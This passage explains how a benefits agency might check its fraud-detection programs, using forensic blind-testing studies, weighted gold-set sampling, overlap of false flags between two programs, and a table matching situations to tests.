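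Forensic laboratories also create cases with known answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff in Houston slipped 51 mock cases into examiners' normal work between December 2015 and June 2021. Examiners reached 570 conclusions without knowing that they were being tested, and the laboratory found none unsatisfactory. But where the right answer was a definite match or non-match, examiners called 40.3 per cent of comparisons inconclusive. *A part-declared blind testing program in firearms examination* (Kerkhoff, Stoel and colleagues) describes how Dutch police ran a similar programme in 2015 and 2016, submitting 21 tests to the national forensic institute as if they were real cases and receiving 53 conclusions.

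The 570 error-free conclusions in the Houston result are weaker evidence than 570 independent ones would be, because they came from only 51 cases and conclusions about the same case may go wrong together. If all 570 were independent, the true error rate would probably be below about 0.5 per cent. If conclusions about the same case always went wrong together, the true rate could be nearly 6 per cent of cases.

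Mock cases are harder for a benefits agency to make, because claimants' lives are more complicated than test bullets. The agency would instead have to investigate real claims thoroughly, without telling investigators what the program had decided. It would also have to include claimants the program never flagged, or the gold set would contain none of the 40 fraudsters the program missed.

Choosing unflagged claimants entirely at random is fair but inefficient, because only about one in 220 is a fraudster. The agency can investigate some groups more heavily as long as everyone has some chance of selection and it records what that chance was. Suppose 1,000 unflagged claimants score between 40 and 49, with 30 fraudsters among them, and the other 7,860 score lower, with 10 fraudsters among them. The agency investigates half of the first group and a tenth of the second:

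| Score | Claimants investigated | Fraudsters it can expect to find | Each one stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 500 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Below 40 | 786 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The estimated total is 40, which is correct. In any one year, chance would typically put the estimate off by about 11, compared with 15 if the agency chose the same number of people at random from the whole group. Weighting works like dividing a district's recorded crime by its share of police patrols, and likewise cannot correct for a group with no chance of selection.

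A gold set can also show whether two programs are independent and how much evidence the second flag adds, even if the programs give only yes-or-no flags. Suppose each program wrongly flags 100 of the 1,000 honest claimants. If their errors were unrelated, about 10 people would be on both lists. If 40 are, the programs share errors, whatever their developers say about their origins. Then 4 per cent of honest claimants get two false flags, instead of 1 per cent. If the programs still both catch 64 per cent of fraudsters, two flags have a likelihood ratio of 16 instead of 64, and the probability of fraud is 25 per cent instead of 57.

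Gold sets go out of date. People find new ways to commit fraud, and a claim form from five years ago may lack questions that the current program relies on. If developers keep choosing whichever version does best on the same cases, they will also gradually fit the program to those cases. The agency would need to add newly investigated cases every year and hide some of them from the developers.

### Choosing a test

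The right test depends mainly on what the organisation can observe and what it can safely change:

| Situation | Test | What it may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two databases hold detailed entries about the same people | Shared errors | A copied label in an otherwise accurate database |
| An organisation can slightly change a program's output without hurting anyone | Known noise | Feedback that is slow, or that never returns to a system the organisation can see |
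| A person confirms a program's answer | Blind review | Habits the reviewer shares with the program |
| Developers retrain a program on its own answers | Gold set | Changes since somebody collected the cases |
| Two programs give yes-or-no flags | Overlap of false flags in a gold set | Errors in kinds of case the gold set lacks |

An agency with little money should start with the blind review. Reviewing about 50 flagged files could show within weeks whether officers were merely repeating the program's answer, while the sample of unflagged claimants alone would require almost 1,300 investigations. If seeing the flag makes a large difference to officers' decisions, the agency can stop counting those confirmations as separate evidence even before it knows how often the program is wrong.
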